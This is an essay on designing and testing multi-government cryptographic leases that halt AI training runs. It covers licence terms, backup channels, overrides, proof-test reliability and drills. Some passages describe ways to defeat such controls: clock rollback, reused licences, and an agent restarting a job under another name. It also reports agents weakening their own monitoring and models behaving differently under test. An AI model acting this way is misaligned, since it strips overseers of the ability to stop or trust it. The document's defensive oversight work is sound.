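A licence that lasts for days protects a run only from attacks that end before the licence expires. If licences last 72 hours and are renewed every 12 hours, the members have at least 60 hours to restore contact after an attack begins blocking renewals. An attacker who can block renewals for ten days will still halt the run, and a term long enough to outlast that attack would let a defiant operator continue for ten days after consent ends.

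Alternative channels are more promising because they don't require a longer term. Even 100,000 accelerators with 10,000 security blocks each would need only a billion 128-bit nonces (16 gigabytes) and a billion signatures of a typical 64 bytes (64 gigabytes), which fit together on one portable drive. A courier has to carry the drive only past the break in the network. If someone has cut the data centre's cable, the courier can drive to the nearest working connection. If the attack has disabled the signing offices, couriers may have to fly to several capitals, and a 24-hour term could run out before they return.

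Couriers also conflict with the rule that a chip should discard each nonce after a few minutes so that the operator cannot save signed licences for later. If a nonce lasts 12 hours to allow for the journey, an operator could hold back a licence for up to 12 hours and add that time to the halting delay. An end date in each licence would solve this if the chip has a clock the operator cannot change.

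Key backups work well against accidental loss and simple sabotage. Suppose each storage site has a 1% chance of losing its copy each year, and the sites fail independently. If each of the five governments keeps one copy of its share, the chance that at least two lose theirs is about 0.1% a year. With three copies each, it is practically zero.

More copies give thieves more targets. If each site also has a 1% chance of theft each year, keeping three copies instead of one makes thieves nearly 80 times as likely to obtain the four shares they need to forge renewals. The risk is still only about four in a million a year, but a state that coordinated raids on several sites would have a much better chance.

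Each government has to control its own backups. If the host state stores a backup of another member's share and can decrypt it, the host can keep signing for that member after that member withdraws.

### How spacecraft and drones respond to lost contact

Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a valid command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the onboard software tries other receivers or antennas in case the silence comes from a broken radio.

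In April 1978, the controllers of NASA's Voyager 2 forgot to send a command before a timer on the spacecraft ran out. The spacecraft then switched from its main receiver to a backup, which turned out to be faulty. It later switched back, but the main receiver soon failed for good. The controllers had to wait about a week for the timer to run out again and return the spacecraft to the faulty backup, which they have relied on ever since. An AI project might likewise not discover that its backup channel is broken until it needs that channel. Sending some ordinary renewals through the backup would reveal the fault earlier.

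Drones respond within seconds of losing their link to the pilot. A typical one hovers briefly, then flies back to its starting point and lands, and the pilot can take over again if the link returns. In US airspace, the drone may also broadcast transponder code 7400 so that air traffic controllers know it has lost its link.

| System | What it does while contact might return | What it does if contact stays lost |
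|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Tries other receivers and antennas | Stays in a safe state or follows stored instructions |
| Drone | Hovers, then flies home | Lands |
| AI lease | Tries backup channels, warns the members and saves a checkpoint | Halts the job and erases the keys |

An AI cluster can take similar steps, but it has to finish them before the term ends. Spacecraft and drone operators want contact restored, so a few extra minutes or days of trying do no harm. But an AI operator who wants to finish a forbidden run would benefit from every extra hour, and might cut the link to get more time.

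### Continuing after expiry

An operator has little justification for continuing a training run after its lease expires. It can resume from a checkpoint, so the main harm from an accidental halt is idle time. Continuing to run a deployed model is easier to justify if stopping it could lead to deaths, an outage has clearly caused the expiry, and no older model can take over. A separate lease for essential services should cover most such cases. But a long enough outage could end that lease too, so the members may want an emergency override.

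An override that requires the usual four signatures out of five is a late renewal. If three signatures are enough, stopping the run takes three refusals instead of two. If one party can use the override alone, the other members cannot stop the run without that party's agreement, even if they all refuse to renew.

Some overrides are unintentional. In 2008, VMware told customers that its code contained no "licensing backdoor", but customers could get around the expiry by setting the server's clock back. The company warned that this might break mail servers and other programs that depend on the correct time. Some Logitech users also got their app working by setting the clock back in 2026, according to Cult of Mac. An operator that can change the clock used to enforce an AI lease can likewise override its expiry.

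Mozilla's temporary suspension of its own check was also an override by one party, but it was reasonable because Mozilla had issued the certificate and had not meant to withdraw its approval. A chip manufacturer could similarly disable an AI lease's expiry check by signing new firmware that omits it, perhaps under orders from its government. Before accepting new firmware, the chips should therefore also require signatures from at least as many members as a renewal does.

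If the members still want an emergency extension for a deployed model, they can agree on its limits beforehand. For example, they might allow it once, for 24 hours, and only for named hospitals and power companies. Signed refusals from a blocking group should cancel the extension, but the full 24 hours count towards the halting delay for those services, just as a grace period would.

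## Testing that the lease works

The 270 renewals in a 90-day run check only that the lease lets the run continue, so the members have to test separately that it can stop the run. California's November recommendations would require AI companies to have "verified" protocols for shutting down their models (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). To verify a lease, the members need a written procedure with a pass mark for each step.

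### An acceptance test in five steps

The procedure below tests the five-state lease, which has a 24-hour term and needs four signatures. The pass marks are suggestions, and the members should set their own before the first test so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result.

| Step | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Let the lease lapse on a small cluster | Two governments stop signing right after a renewal, on a few hundred accelerators of the type the project will use | Training continues for the full 24 hours and stops within 15 minutes after that |
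| 2. Let it lapse on the full run | Two governments do the same during the first week of training | The same |
| 3. Time the last chip | During step 2, inspectors record when each accelerator last worked on the job | Every accelerator meets the deadline |
| 4. Try to restart without new signatures | Testers try used licences, a renewal with three signatures, a clock set back and older firmware | Every attempt fails |
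| 5. Restore the run | Four governments sign, and the operator reloads the last checkpoint | Training resumes within four hours, and its error matches the earlier record |

The lapse begins right after a renewal because that gives the longest halting delay. The operator also has to act defiantly, ignoring the warnings and continuing to train to the end. In an orderly halt, the operator stops the run before the lease expires, so the test would pass even if the enforcing component were broken.

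The governments should withdraw as they would in a real dispute, by switching off their signing software in their own countries. If a technician at the data centre marks the lease as expired instead, the test skips most of the system. Google learned a similar lesson from an outage of Google Calendar. Its engineers had tested extensively, but the tests did not follow the same path as real use, so they did not show how a change would behave.

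Step 3 needs the stopping time of the slowest chip because an average can hide a slow one. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter on running reliable services, gives the example of a system that typically answers in about 50 milliseconds but takes 20 times as long for 5% of requests. Google suggests watching high percentiles, such as the 99.9th, but even the 99.9th is too lenient for a lease. If 99.9% of 100,000 chips stop on time, the remaining 100 are enough to fill twelve eight-chip servers, each able to run a copy of a large model.

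Inspectors should measure power at the accelerators, not at the grid connection, because the backup power that Colgan and colleagues describe can keep the chips running without the grid. A current probe alone could mislead them, because a chip doing meaningless arithmetic to protect the grid still draws power, so they should also record when the chips last exchanged training results.

If any restart attempt in step 4 succeeds, the engineers have to fix the fault and go back to step 1, because the repair may have changed how the chips halt. The four-hour mark in step 5 is fairly generous. In Lablup's records, jobs that staff restarted by hand were down for a median of 3.3 hours, though on a much smaller cluster.

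If engineers test the lease in the first week of the full run, the model is still weak, so a failed stop does little harm, and they have most of the run left in which to use a repaired lease. If the restart attempts take two hours and recovery takes four, the idle accelerators cost $1.5 million at $2.50 an hour each. Repeating half an hour of lost training brings the total to about $1.6 million, or 0.3% of what the accelerators cost over 90 days.

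### Testing for both errors

A faulty lease can let a run continue after the members withdraw their support, or stop a run that enough of them still support. The members have to test for both errors, because a lease that never stopped any run would pass every test for wrongful stops.

| Situation | Correct result |
|---|---|
| One government stops signing | The run continues |
| Two governments stop signing | The run halts when the term ends |
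| The main link to the cluster fails but the backup works | The run continues |
| One heartbeat goes missing and the next arrives | The run continues |
| All five governments sign, but nothing reaches the cluster for 24 hours | The run halts |

The last case is an accidental expiry, but the enforcing component has done its job.

Five governments can form five groups of four, which should be able to renew the lease, and ten groups of three, which should not. Testers could try all fifteen groups in a day on a small cluster with a ten-minute term. This would catch mistakes such as a key registered to the wrong government.

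Ten successful halts are limited evidence that a lease is reliable, because a lease that failed a quarter of the time would still pass all ten tests about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%, testers need 59 successes in a row, which is practical only on the small cluster.

Accidental expiry is even harder to measure directly. By the earlier estimate, this lease would expire by accident 0.54 times a year without extra safeguards, so a 90-day run would have about an 88% chance of avoiding one. Staff therefore can't learn much about the accident rate from an uneventful run, but they can learn more from near misses. Each heartbeat should arrive with 16 hours left on the lease, and if one goes missing, the next arrives with only eight. Staff should record the time left at every renewal and investigate whenever it falls below 16 hours.

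### Why an untested stop becomes less reliable

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that emergency shutdown systems are already standard in refineries and chemical plants. Such a system may include a valve that stays open for years and has to close in an emergency. If the valve seizes while open, the plant runs normally and nobody notices. Engineers look for such hidden failures with periodic "proof tests", and estimate how often the system would fail when needed:

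average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the number of hidden failures per year and T is the time between tests, in years. The chance that a hidden failure is present rises from close to zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one, so it averages about λT/2.

Suppose a lease has 0.1 hidden failures a year, or one every ten years. With yearly tests, the average probability that it fails to stop a run is 0.1 × 1/2, or 5%. With quarterly tests, it is 0.1 × 0.25/2, or 1.25%. This failure rate is invented, since nobody has operated such a lease long enough to measure it.

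The members can also use the formula to choose a test interval. If they accept a 1% average probability of failure, the interval is 2 × 0.01/0.1 = 0.2 years, or 73 days. Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* quotes the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, a process-industry safety standard that requires companies to set their test frequency with this kind of calculation.

The formula depends on several assumptions, some of which fit an AI lease poorly.

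| Assumption | How well it fits a lease |
|---|---|
| Hidden failures occur at random and at a steady rate | A software update can introduce one at any time, so engineers should repeat the small-cluster test after each update |
| λT is small | It is 0.1 with yearly tests, which is small enough |
| Each test reveals every hidden failure | A test on a small cluster will miss some |
| Repairs take little time | If a repair takes 30 days and the run continues meanwhile, the probability rises by about 0.8 percentage points |
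| The system rarely has to act | One withdrawal every two years is rare enough if tests are frequent |
| Failures have nothing to do with the need to stop | A hostile operator may disable the lease because the members are about to withdraw |

The last assumption is the most serious problem. The formula covers wear, neglect and honest mistakes, so a low figure doesn't show that the lease can withstand tampering. To test that, the members need inspections and attacks by their own experts.

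Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016) write in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests* that assuming tests reveal every fault is overly optimistic for many applications, because deliberately upsetting an industrial process is often impractical or even dangerous. A training run is easier to test fully because it can resume from a checkpoint, but interrupting a deployed model that hospitals use could be as impractical or dangerous as upsetting an industrial process.

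*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, calculates the effect of testing only part of a system. In its example, a valve has 0.016 hidden failures a year and gets a full test every four years, when the plant shuts down, so its average probability of failure is 3.2%. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect a little over half of those failures, lowers the probability to 1.5%. Running the partial test every hour would lower it only to 1.4%, because the other faults stay hidden until the next shutdown.

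The small-cluster test has the same weakness. It can reveal a broken signature check, but probably not a fault that appears only when 100,000 accelerators request licences at once. Suppose a lease has an average of 0.1 hidden failures a year, and the small test can detect 70% of them. With small tests every quarter and a full test every year, the average probability of failure is (0.07 × 0.25 + 0.03 × 1)/2, or 2.4%. If the members run the full test only every three years, it rises to 5.4%, even if they run every small test on schedule.

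The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, relies less on testing. It would fine companies up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a shutdown capability, and after an emergency order, officials would check compliance by audit, inspection or similar means. But its text requires no regular drills, and a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that never tested its switch might discover a defect only when it received its first real order.

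### What a project could copy from Google's planned outages

When a service almost never fails, people can also stop planning for its failure. Google's Chubby is a lock service, which lets computers agree on which of them controls a shared resource. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other teams assumed it never would and built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, many of the resulting outages were visible to the public.

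Google responded by taking Chubby down on purpose. In any quarter when real failures had not already pushed its availability below the target, the reliability team scheduled an outage. Teams whose services depended on Chubby then discovered this soon after adding the dependency. Google also recommends an "error budget", an agreed rate at which a service may miss its targets, because perfect reliability is unrealistic and costly.

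A joint project could allow each training run or deployment a set amount of halted time per quarter, say 24 hours. If accidental halts used ten hours, the staff could use some of the other 14 for a drill. A real lapse of the lease could replace the drill if inspectors measured how long the last chip took to stop and tested whether the run could restart without signatures.

Planned outages would be especially useful for deployed models. The operator could give advance notice and then let the lease lapse for an hour in one region at a time, while the separate lease for essential services stayed in force. A company whose software broke during that hour would learn that its fallback did not work, with much less disruption than a real withdrawal would cause. Before having to decide whether to withdraw the model, the members would also learn how many customers depended on it. Regional drills would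 not reveal a fault that appears only when every server halts together.

Google can bring Chubby back by itself, but the five-state project needs four signatures to restart. Two governments could therefore refuse to end a drill until they got a concession. The drill would give them no new veto, since they could already halt the run by refusing an ordinary renewal. Holding drills well away from tense negotiations would still be sensible.

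### Warning signs during operation

A lease can pass its acceptance test and then weaken as staff make small changes for convenience. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, by the industrial control systems maker Yokogawa, makes a similar point about safety equipment. Designers calculate the equipment's reliability from assumptions about testing and maintenance, so its real reliability depends on how its owners test and maintain it.

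| Warning sign | What staff should record | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts sign the renewals and nobody reviews the evidence | Who made each scheduled decision, and how long they had the evaluators' report | Someone approves a long report within minutes, or a script approves it |
| Stocks of spare licences grow | Licences issued but not yet used, for each chip | The stock exceeds the agreed limit |
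| Grace periods get longer | The length, reason and approver of each extension | Staff request a second extension for the same reason |
| Drills slip | Days since the last successful full halt | The gap exceeds the interval the members used to calculate reliability |

The design includes automatic heartbeats between scheduled reviews, so a script is a bad sign only when it replaces the review and makes renewal a formality. Postponed drills usually get too little attention because each postponement seems harmless. Running drills yearly instead of quarterly raises the average probability of failure in the example from 1.25% to 5%, even with the same hardware.

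Spare licences and grace periods both lengthen the halting delay, and an official who sees only the written term would not notice the change. The project should therefore recalculate the longest possible delay every week and send it to all the governments.

The members can also make renewal depend on testing. The enforcing component could reject any heartbeat that lacks a signed record of a successful full halt in the past 100 days. Postponing a drill for too long would then halt the run. Inspectors could block renewal by refusing to sign the record, so no single member should control them.

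### Keeping the AI system out of its own renewals

An AI system should have no part in renewing the lease that authorizes it. If it can sign heartbeats, store licences or change the code that checks them, the lease is no longer an independent limit on it. An agent could get around the lease even if it had no wish to survive. For example, an engineer might tell it to keep the training run going and fix any faults. It could treat a failed renewal as a fault, then load a saved licence or restart the job under another name.

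ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an October report in which OpenAI said its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

Renewal is safest in a small, fixed program that contains no AI model and runs on machines the authorized system cannot reach. People should review every change to that program, including changes that another AI system writes. The agents that maintain the cluster may need to know when the lease expires so they can save a checkpoint, but they don't need the power to extend it.

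The system can also influence renewal through the evidence, even without access to the keys. If officials ask it to summarise its own safety tests, it could leave out a bad result. Evaluators should therefore send their findings directly to the governments, with the original records attached.

The members can add a check for this risk to the acceptance test. During the small-cluster lapse, testers would give the maintenance agents their usual instructions, including one to keep the job running, and say nothing about the lease. The agents would pass if none tried to obtain or reuse a licence, change a clock or alter a log. Since a model may behave better when it recognises a test, the members should also check that the agents' accounts lack permissions to do any of these things.
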